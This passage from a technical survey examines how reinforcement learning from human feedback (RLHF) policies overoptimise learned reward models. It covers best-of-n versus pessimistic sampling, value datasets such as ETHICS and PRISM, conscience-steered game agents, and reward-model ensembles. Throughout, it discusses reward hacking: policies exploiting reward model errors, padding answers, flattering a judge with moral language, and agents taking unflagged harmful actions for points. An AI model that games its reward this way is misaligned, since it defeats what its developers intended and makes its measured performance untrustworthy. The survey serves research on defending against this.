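As n grows, the draws are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also a badly overrated one, which increases the second. If C = 10 and ε = 0.0001, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the first is almost zero but the second has reached 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases best-of-n does get worse at about this rate.

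Even the best choice of n can leave an avoidable loss of order (Cε)^(1/3), or about 0.1 in the example. As before, no method can always avoid a loss of order √(Cε), or about 0.03. Best-of-n can match this lower figure if no answer is vastly more likely under the good policy than under the reference policy.

Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, reaches the lower figure in general. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by

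max(0, (proxy reward − λ)/β)

where β sets the caution and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exact solution for a policy that maximises proxy reward minus β/2 times chi-squared divergence. In practice, the method draws a batch of answers and calculates λ from their scores. It then goes through the answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

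For example, suppose four answers start out equally likely and score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. At β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.4 and the weights are 3, 0, 1 and 0, so the new policy gives the first answer 75% of the time and the third 25%.

The pessimistic weights have the clearest advantage over a KL penalty when errors are rare. In the earlier example, the reward model gives one worthless output in a million a score of 2. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the policy would earn an average reward of 0.95 if the bad output didn't exist. Because it does, the policy gives it about 99.99% of the time. The penalty for always giving it is only 0.69 points, less than the extra proxy reward it brings. With the pessimistic weights at β = 0.01, the penalty for the same choice would be 5,000 points. The policy then gives the bad output about once in 9,000 answers and earns an average true reward of 0.95.

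Drawing more answers brings the result closer to this policy without increasing the pressure, because β and the number of draws are set separately. The guarantee therefore holds for any large enough number of draws. Performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best value of β depends on ε and C, and the developer usually knows neither.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, with reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On the school problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%. Many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison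 also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at 8,192. A developer who could check the answers would have chosen a smaller n.

### Hedging and calibration

A developer who limits optimisation also needs to know where to set the limit. Aouad and colleagues' rule is that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give a starting value. Khalaf and colleagues instead use examples with known true rewards to look for the setting where the true reward peaks. They call this hedging, and their algorithm for it HedgeTune.

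HedgeTune can adjust n in best-of-n or tune either of two gentler variants. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy reward), where λ here sets the strength of selection. With the four scores above and λ = 10, the top answer has an 86% chance of being picked. Best-of-Poisson always picks the top answer, but the number of answers it draws is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum needed for the same average proxy reward. A developer can therefore use it to try out different strengths of KL penalty without retraining the model for each one.

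The true reward can have more than one peak, so HedgeTune could settle on a lower one. A developer can reduce that risk by testing a wide range of settings.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second setting, which controls how much the policy relies on the reference model's own confidence. They choose outputs with probability proportional to

reference(y)^α · exp(β · proxy reward)

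Here a larger β means stronger optimisation. Raising α above 1 favours answers that are already likely under the reference model, and setting it to 0 ignores the reference model's probabilities. Keeping α at 1 and β at 0 or above essentially gives HedgeTune. The new method also allows β to be negative, which favours answers with lower proxy scores.

They calibrated both settings on 200 multiple-choice science questions with known answers and tested them on 4,041 others. The reference model answered 63.4% of the questions correctly, and the researchers set how often an artificial proxy favoured the right answer. Calibration gave the proxy heavy weight when it was accurate and shifted weight to the reference model as the proxy's accuracy fell. Once the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, β became negative, because a proxy that usually favours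 wrong answers helps to rule them out. HedgeTune's restricted version stopped using the proxy at that point.

In a second experiment, the researchers combined the confidence scores of four small language models to choose among answers to school mathematics problems. When the weakest model wrote the answers, calibrated selection raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%, while ordinary best-of-n reached 59.4% at best. When the strongest model wrote them, calibrated selection raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.3%, and ordinary best-of-n did equally well. The researchers acknowledge that both experiments used small models and questions with a single correct answer.

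Two hundred labelled examples may be enough to find a reasonable setting when anyone can check the answers, and that is far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons that can go into a reward model. Questions about what people value have no set of correct answers to check against, so the setting would have to be calibrated on human ratings and would inherit any bias in them.

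## Do datasets of human values make the objective harder to game?

Limiting how hard a reward model is optimised doesn't correct its mistakes. Developers can also try to correct them by training on data that record people's values more fully. For this to work, the dataset has to contain the values that matter, and the model has to learn them accurately, including in cases the data don't cover. A large dataset doesn't guarantee accurate learning. The learned function also has to keep ranking outputs correctly when another system searches for whatever scores highest, which a good test score doesn't guarantee.

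### ETHICS, a dataset of agreed judgements

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples of moral judgement in everyday English. Four of its five parts draw on theories of ethics, and the fifth on common sense. The table shows each part with the accuracy of ALBERT-xxlarge, the model that did best on average in 2020:

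| Part | What the model has to judge | Chance | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 6.3% | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 6.3% | 64.1% | 37.2% |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | 8.2% | 64.1% | 37.8% |
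| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 50% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 50% | 85.1% | 59.0% |

Hired workers wrote most of the examples. Other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded those that caused much disagreement. The longer commonsense stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the author behaved badly. The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. The labels are meant for ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason.

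The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India later agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels, so the judgements carry over fairly well to at least one other country. One might expect high agreement because the contentious cases had been removed.

ETHICS therefore records values mainly where people agree, but a system that optimises a value function won't stay within those cases. A good value model should at least be less certain outside them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 stories that had split Reddit voters. Given one contentious story and one clear-cut story, the models were more uncertain about the contentious one only 56 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

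The utilitarianism part of ETHICS is the closest to a reward model. Workers wrote pairs of situations and ranked them by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them, and other workers checked the rankings. This produced about 23,000 pairs. The researchers then trained language models to assign each situation a single number, its utility, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as for reward models. But ETHICS workers judged which situation was better for the person in it, whereas RLHF raters judge which answer is better.

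### How accurately models learned it

The low scores for justice, deontology and virtue ethics are partly due to strict marking, because a model had to get every example in a related group right. For justice, the chance of guessing a whole group correctly is one in 16, which corresponds to four yes-or-no questions. If the model's mistakes were independent, a score of 59.9% would mean it answered about 88% of the individual questions correctly.

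The harder test is more informative about optimisation than the ordinary one. The researchers removed examples from it that models could answer from superficial cues, and ALBERT-xxlarge's average score fell from 71.0% on the ordinary test to 47.9% on the harder one. GPT-3, which they gave a few examples instead of further training, averaged 39.3% and 32.3% respectively. Selecting difficult examples of the same kinds was enough to expose many more mistakes, even though no system was searching for high scores.

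These accuracies are out of date. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested three open models from 2024 on 100 commonsense and 100 deontology questions. Without further training, Gemma-2-9B answered 81.0% correctly, Gemma-2-27B 78.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 62.5%. These figures don't show how far models have improved since 2020, because they leave out three of the five parts of ETHICS and mark each deontology question separately. They also don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do, since those are far more capable. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so later models may have been trained on its test questions.

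The average accuracy hides some strange errors. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at the utilities assigned by RoBERTa-large, which ranked 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs correctly:

| Situation | Utility |
|---|---|
| I won $100,000. | 15.2 |
| I won $101,000. | 14.9 |
| I won $101,101. | 11.5 |
| My cup is half full. | 0.2 |
| My cup is half empty. | −1.7 |

The function's utilities for the first and third prizes differ by 3.7, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to a 98% chance that the smaller prize is more pleasant. If a policy initially produced either prize with equal probability, optimising this function with β = 1 would make it produce the smaller one about 40 times as often as the larger one. The model also gave a higher utility to the death of everyone on Earth than to a severe car accident.

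The way people collected the pairs may help to explain this. Many pairs are variants of one event, such as eating a sour apple or a detergent capsule. The loss compares only the two situations within a pair, so few if any training examples would have compared a car accident with human extinction. The test used pairs of the same kind. An optimiser, by contrast, compares all the outcomes it can reach with one another.

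Whether learned values extend sensibly to new cases depends on which cases a model treats as alike. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their agents repeatedly chose one of ten actions, drawn from a list of 50, and received people's rating of the chosen action plus noise. Each agent had a fixed table of how similar the actions were. If people disapproved of stealing sweets, an agent with a good table would also avoid actions that people consider similar to stealing.

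Agents whose similarity tables were closer to people's judgements chose fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on actions they had not tried. This held for ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. It suggests that values learned from a limited dataset will generalise better in a model that groups situations as people do. However, the agents always received the human rating itself, so they had no learned proxy to exploit.

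### What ordinary preference data contain

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers, not on datasets designed around ethics. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, examined which values such data contain. They built a list of seven groups of values from articles in philosophy and related journals, and five researchers used it to label 6,501 items from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data:

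| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

The labels were fairly consistent. All five researchers separately labelled the same 200 items, and their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then trained a classifier on the labels and applied it to all of hh-rlhf and two other datasets. Information seeking and wisdom dominated all three. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct.

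About a fifth of the examples in ETHICS concern justice because its designers chose that share, whereas the share in hh-rlhf depends on what people happened to ask a chatbot. If 3.12% of hh-rlhf's 169,352 comparisons concern justice, that is still a lot of data, about 5,300 comparisons. But a reward model's overall accuracy would depend little on how well it handles them. A model that was right on 80% of the other comparisons and guessed on the justice ones would have an overall accuracy of 79%.

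The audit also can't show how much each value would affect the scores of a reward model trained on the data. Obi and colleagues included both the chosen and the rejected answers, but a reward model learns only from the difference between them. Suppose somebody asks about tenants' rights and both answers treat the tenant fairly. An auditor could reasonably file both under justice, but if the annotator preferred the clearer one, the reward model learns nothing about justice from that choice. Or an annotator might have chosen an answer filed under information seeking because it was the honest one. The researchers also found that some of the answers annotators preferred were unethical, and more data of that kind would make the objective worse.

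### Broader comparisons

Some newer datasets try to include more people and more disagreement. One is *PRISM*, the source of the earlier question about South Africa's president. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the project recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples matched to the British and American censuses, and encouraged them to discuss values and controversial subjects. Each rating is linked to its rater's profile. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised training, reports that participants came from 75 countries and that each wrote a short "constitution" describing how an AI system should behave. They then rated answers from up to four models at a time.

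A dataset can have varied raters but offer them too little choice of answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the models generating the answers produce only secular ones, raters can't show a preference for a faith-based answer, however many raters there are.

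To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic security versus self-expression. Their choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and the models matched only 41% of human preference scores. On average across the models, a set of four answers from one model contained no traditional answer about 85% of the time.

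The researchers then tested whether training could recover the missing values. They kept PRISM's prompts but had a GPT-4o judge choose answers according to one value at a time, and trained models with four methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones on the chosen value about as often as chance. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, and training on those answers raised the win rates to around 70 to 90%.

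This is good evidence that the choice of candidate answers limits what a model can learn. It isn't evidence about gaming, because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so a policy that exploited the judge's errors would have achieved a higher win rate. Using one judge was still reasonable for comparing the datasets, since its errors affected all of them.

Zhang and colleagues used the new way of generating answers to build *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single prompt. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in words.

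Theory gives a reason to expect broader data to help under optimisation. In the earlier bound √(Cε) on a reward model's average error, C is the largest factor by which the policy makes any output more likely than it is in the data. If a kind of answer becomes four times as common in the data, a policy can produce it four times as often with the same C. But the benefit depends on ε staying the same, and more varied answers may be harder to score accurately, which would raise ε.

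Disagreement recorded in a dataset can also be lost in training. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a secular answer and 40% a religious one. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores the secular answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, optimisation with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 makes the secular answer appear 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer the other one. Developers can avoid this by learning separate reward functions for different people or groups, if the data show who preferred what, as PRISM's do.

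### Better-checked comparisons

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) focused on label quality. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. In the first stage, people verified a small part of the data, and language models used those decisions as a guide to label similar examples. The team repeatedly looked for comparisons like those its current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the millions of remaining comparisons without human help.

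The annotators worked under much better conditions than somebody clicking a thumbs-up. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked. The team measured how much this helped by having the same annotators check data in three ways and training a reward model on each result:

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new checking (starting model) | 71.0 |
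| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The above, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Full protocol, including search and other tools | 74.2 |

Careful checking therefore added about eight times as much as quick human judgement. In tests on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve the starting model, while 290,000 curated ones were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The best final model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for that earlier model.

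Some of the improvement is on errors that policies are known to exploit. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge the substance of answers that differ in style. On its hardest comparisons, the new model scored 93.5% and the earlier one 54.0%. It would be harder for a policy to gain reward from such a reward model by changing only the style of its answers.

Liu and colleagues also ran best-of-n on five difficult tasks. Results kept improving as n increased for all eight of their reward models on every task, with the exception of one 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions. This test is more relevant to Goodhart's law than a benchmark score because it measures what happens as selection gets stronger. But these tasks have checkable answers. Good data may have taught the reward models to recognise correct answers without making their judgements of kindness or fairness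 equally hard to game. Liu and colleagues mention a concurrent study that found more data improved reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

The automatic filtering could also miss biased labels. In the second stage, the pipeline kept a comparison without further checks if the current reward model agreed with its label. A comparison would therefore pass if the model and the label shared a bias, such as favouring confident answers, and benchmarks with the same bias wouldn't reveal it.

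### Why a value function has to withstand search

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* why learning values accurately isn't enough. Suppose a neural network scores outcomes by how much people would value them, and a second system tries to maximise that score. The second system then has an incentive to find outcomes that the network overrates. This puts the network in the same position as an image classifier facing adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The paper concludes that learned reward functions need to be adversarially robust, and that developers should test them regularly for loopholes.

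Work on adversarial examples often restricts the attacker to tiny changes, such as edits to an image that people don't notice. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that an optimiser need not be restricted in this way. It can produce an output unlike anything in the data, and there may be no person checking for odd results. A value function that remains accurate under small changes to familiar answers could still fail badly on unfamiliar ones.

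They also describe success as a value function so hard to game that the easiest way to score well is to do what it was meant to reward. They write that a fully robust value function "should be safe to optimize".

This conclusion is close to true by definition. Maximising a proxy is safe if the proxy is nearly right about every possible output, as the discussion of unlimited optimisation showed. The requirement can be relaxed a little, because optimisation favours outputs that the proxy overrates, not those it underrates. Suppose a value function never overrates anything by more than 0.05 and gives some available answer a score of 0.9. The highest-scoring answer must score at least 0.9, so its true value is at least 0.85. This holds however badly the function underrates other answers, although the system may then miss a better one.

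The hard part is showing that a value function doesn't badly overrate anything. A successful attack proves that it isn't robust, but a failed one, like Kwa and colleagues' search for overrated token sequences, may only mean that the attacker searched in the wrong places. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that defences against adversarial examples were struggling to keep up with attacks, even under the narrower definition of robustness.

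Robust training also can't correct mistakes in the labels. A value function that reproduced raters' approvals perfectly would still reward the robot's fake grasp.

### Steering game-playing agents with a learned conscience

A few experiments have used models of human values to guide agents. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built Jiminy Cricket, a test suite of 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. They spent six months marking every morally significant event in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

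Their agent learned Q(action), an estimate of the future game points that each action would bring. A RoBERTa-large model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS also gave each action an immorality score. If the score was above a threshold, the agent used a lower value:

Q′(action) = Q(action) − 10

The penalty is so large that it effectively bans the action. For comparison, the researchers also tried an oracle, which used the game's own annotations instead of the learned model. Immorality in the table is the total severity of an agent's harmful actions in an episode, with each action counting from 1 to 3:

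| Agent | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Conscience trained on ETHICS | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The learned conscience reduced immorality by 39% and hardly affected progress, so knowledge from ETHICS was useful in a very different setting. However, this was only about 41% of the oracle's reduction. RoBERTa-large had classified 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense examples correctly, but only 63.4% of the harder ones. It also judged each action from a short sentence such as "I take the lantern", which leaves out whose lantern it is.

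An agent can benefit from the conscience's mistakes, because a harmful action that earns points remains available if the model fails to flag it. But the agent gets nothing for making an acceptable action look more virtuous, so a ban is much less demanding than using the same model as a reward. The researchers found some evidence that the threshold mattered. When they subtracted the raw immorality score instead of using a threshold, immorality was 2.42 and the agent completed less of the games.

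### Changing how strongly the conscience steers

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a larger benchmark with 134 text-based games and labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other behaviour. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of its games to test a conscience whose influence they could vary. They trained agents to earn game points, then trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation. When the agent acts, its probability of choosing an action is

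(1 − α) · P(action from the points-seeking agent) + α · P(action from the classifier)

The classifier gives higher probabilities to actions that seem less likely to involve the violation. At α = 0 it has no influence, and at α = 1 it makes the choice alone. The table gives violations as a percentage of those committed by an agent acting at random. For the two mixed agents, each column comes from an agent steered away from that particular violation:

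| Agent | Game points | Killing | Deception | Stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 134 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 102 | 98 | 105 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 | 93 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 | 71 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 30 | 34 | 43 |

Stronger steering reduced these violations, but the agents also earned fewer points. At α = 1 they earned no more than a random agent. Agents trained with the conscience that Pan and colleagues had used lost far fewer points, but they still behaved about as badly as random ones.

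The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy, which is less impressive when violations are rare. For killing, there were nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. A classifier that was right 89% of the time on both kinds would catch about 89 of the killings and wrongly flag about 2,200 harmless choices. Avoiding flagged choices would then rule out many harmless options, and the agent could still choose the missed killings to gain points.

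Steering away from one harm could also increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying. They suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. This resembles the theory of omitted attributes, in which optimising the attributes a proxy includes can sacrifice those it leaves out. The trade may be a good one here, but a classifier for killing alone can't be used to judge this because it doesn't measure the other harms.

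One result looks like overoptimisation. When the researchers applied their method to agents that already had a conscience from training, trespassing and stealing were lowest at α = 0.6 and higher when the classifier had more influence. Mixing probabilities can't produce such a minimum within a single decision, because the chance of a violation changes linearly with α. The minimum must come from how early choices affect which scenes the agent reaches, or from chance, since each score averages only ten playthroughs per agent. For other violations, stronger steering worked better. Even at α = 1, the agent draws actions at random from the classifier's probabilities instead of always taking the top-scoring one, so α doesn't measure how thoroughly the agent searches for high scores.

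### Training on moral rewards

Singh's 2026 study made moral judgement part of the reward. The models played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. In one version, extra reward depended on whether their actions were moral. In another, a language model scored their written moral reasoning from 0 to 4.

Singh then tested the models on 30 stories about subjects such as corruption and whistleblowing, with and without adversarial prompts meant to make them abandon their principles. The main measure is how much worse their choices became under attack, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The results for training on judged reasoning were:

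| Model | Worsening under attack, before → after training | ETHICS accuracy, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.162 → 0.031 | 78.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.180 → 0.061 | 81.0% → 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 → 0.027 | 62.5% → 62.5% |

The largest model became much more resistant but lost about 11 points of accuracy on ETHICS. With 200 questions, the margin of error on that loss is about nine points, so some decline is likely but its size is uncertain. The smaller Gemma model became more resistant without losing accuracy, which suggests that greater resistance does not always reduce accuracy. Llama's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

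A larger test of the 27-billion-parameter model used 205 stories, added some adversarial prompts to the training, and repeated the training with five random seeds. Training reduced the worsening under attack from 0.175 to 0.030. Random rewards barely changed it, even with the same adversarial prompts, so the moral content of the reward made a difference. One type of attack still had a substantial effect on the trained model.

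Hendrycks and Mazeika want a different kind of robustness. The attacks tested whether the trained policy would keep behaving well, but nobody attacked the judge that supplied the reward. A judge's rewards can teach a policy to resist hostile prompts even if the policy could also learn to fool that judge.

Singh discusses several ways the policy could hack the reward. It might learn to write at length or name ethical theories because the judge scores this highly, without choosing better actions. It might also adopt the judge's moral views, and the study didn't check the judge against human judgements. In earlier results for a model with 2 billion parameters, the judge gave almost every piece of reasoning the same score, so the reward could favour moral language without favouring moral behaviour. The random-reward test rules out the idea that any reward would have worked, but it doesn't rule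 out these forms of reward hacking.

None of the works cited here plots true value against proxy value as a system optimises a learned model of moral values more strongly. Researchers could use Gao and colleagues' method to make such a plot for the utility function trained on ETHICS. They could generate many descriptions of situations, select the highest-scoring ones with best-of-n, and ask people to rank the winners at each n. The error about prize money makes it plausible that people's rankings would stop improving while the utility kept rising, but it doesn't indicate how large n would have to be for this to happen.

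## Which changes to the reward function make it harder to exploit?

A reward model trained on better data still makes some errors, so researchers have also changed how the reward is calculated. They combine several reward models, use a pessimistic estimate from a single model, or remove particular cues that a policy could exploit. Most of these changes have improved results in at least one test. But correcting one error can lead a policy to exploit another, and researchers have seldom checked for this.

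### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that developers usually train on the same comparisons with different random seeds. If each model makes its own mistakes, an answer that fools one of them probably won't fool the others. The policy can be trained on the mean of the scores, on the lowest score, or on the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In this example with invented numbers, the penalty is half the variance of the three scores:

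| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Exploits an error in the first model | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Padded with useless text | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

The mean still ranks the second answer above the honest one, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other two rules rank the second answer last. But all three rules put the padded answer first, because every model scores length too highly, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

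The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If each of k models has errors with variance v, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

v · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

In the earlier example where true reward and error had equal variance, only half of an answer's measured lead over the average reflected true reward. Averaging three reward models with independent errors raises that share to 75%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models raises it to 60%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

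In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested these ensembles in a gold-model experiment like Gao and colleagues' and found that the lowest-score and penalised versions greatly reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic that year, writing in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the paper's best-of-n tests, a language-model judge preferred the ensemble's choices to a single model's, but the ensemble kept errors that all its models shared, such as favouring long summaries.

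Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This makes sense because fine-tuning starts from what the network has already learned about which answers are alike. If the pretrained network represents confident answers and correct answers similarly, every reward model built from it starts with the same tendency to mix them up. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence from Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit value biases from their base models. Separate pretraining is expensive, and it doesn't help with errors in the labels, because all the models learn from the same labels.

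Running several reward models also multiplies the computation needed for scoring. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which need less. They fine-tune several copies of one pretrained network and average the copies' parameters to make a single reward model. If the score were a linear function of the parameters, this model would give exactly the ensemble's mean score. In a deep network, it approximates that mean when the copies' parameters have stayed close enough together. The copies share their pretraining to keep them close, but this is also a source of shared errors. Because the averaged model gives only one score per answer, developers can't use it to penalise answers on which the copies disagree.

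### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

A developer with only one reward model can still be cautious by considering every true reward that the model might be approximating. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r under the reference policy, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It then optimises the policy's performance under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation.

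For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the worst case has a simple form. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and χ² its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The lowest possible gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The standardised true reward equals r times the standardised proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. When the policy raises the average proxy by g, the first part rises by r · g. Of the policy's total divergence χ², g² comes from favouring outputs in proportion to their proxy reward, which leaves the average remainder unchanged. In the worst case, the remaining χ² − g² comes from favouring outputs whose remainder is low.

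Moving away from the reference policy is therefore not harmful in itself. If proxy rewards are spread evenly, best-of-2 makes outputs more likely in proportion to their proxy reward, so χ² equals g² and the second term is zero. With r = 0.8, the true gain is then 0.46 standard deviations whatever the true reward is. Under stronger selection, the gain depends on the true reward. With normally distributed proxy rewards and the same correlation, the worst-case gain is 0.54 standard deviations for best-of-5, 0.05 for best-of-20 and −1.9 for best-of-100.

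The method still needs a value for r, and a sample of ordinary outputs can miss rare errors and make r look too high. Lamparth and colleagues classify the method's effect on true reward as undetermined, because a better worst case doesn't determine the result under the actual true reward. They add that a version restricted to linear combinations of known features performed worse when tested on features it had not seen.

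### Robust regret

Planning for the worst reward can waste useful information. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst possible regret, which is the shortfall from the best available policy. A reward function under which every policy does badly causes little regret, because no other choice would have done much better.

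The version used as an algorithm assumes that the proxy's errors on all the answers to a prompt add up to at most δ. Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and δ is 2. The worst case for absolute reward is that the policy's most common answer is overrated by 2. The policy can only guard against this by giving every answer equally often, including the one that scores 0. The worst case for regret is that an answer the policy rarely gives is really worth 2 more than its score. This error causes the most regret when the answer already scores well, so the policy gives the three answers about 52%, 47% and 2% of the time. If the proxy is right, the average reward is 0.94, compared with 0.63 for the even split.

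Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case one whenever the proxy ranks all the answers correctly. This result doesn't cover the cases that matter most for Goodhart's law, in which the proxy ranks some answers wrongly. When the ranking is correct, the highest-scoring answer is the best one, so there is no need for caution.

Being less cautious can backfire badly when the top-ranked output is the mistake. The earlier reward model is right about all but one of a million outputs, and that one is worthless but scores 2. The errors add up to 2, so δ is set to 2. The worst-case policy spreads its probability over about 1,400 high-scoring outputs and earns a true reward of about 0.999. The regret-based policy gives the worthless output almost every time, because the proxy rates it so far above the rest that avoiding it looks like the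 greater risk.

The practical algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that draws several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The algorithm adds a bonus to answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives, which discourages the policy from settling on a single answer. The error budget δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, since the reward model is probably less reliable far from that policy.

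Wang and colleagues compared it with other defences by training a language model with half a billion parameters. A larger reward model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of comparisons, supplied the gold reward. They included two ensembles and InfoRM, a reward model designed to discard irrelevant information. The table shows each method at its highest gold reward, averaged over five runs, with rewards measured as gains over the starting policy:

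| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Robust regret reached the highest gold reward, but at a lower KL divergence than GRPO. It therefore raised the peak without moving it further from the starting policy, and gold reward could still fall after the peak. The ensembles and InfoRM did worse than ordinary PPO, contrary to what their inventors had found. Results like these depend heavily on tuning, and the team was testing its own method. The team also used the gold model to help choose the error budget and other settings, although not to train the policy. A developer would need human ratings to choose those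 settings.

### Removing false cues

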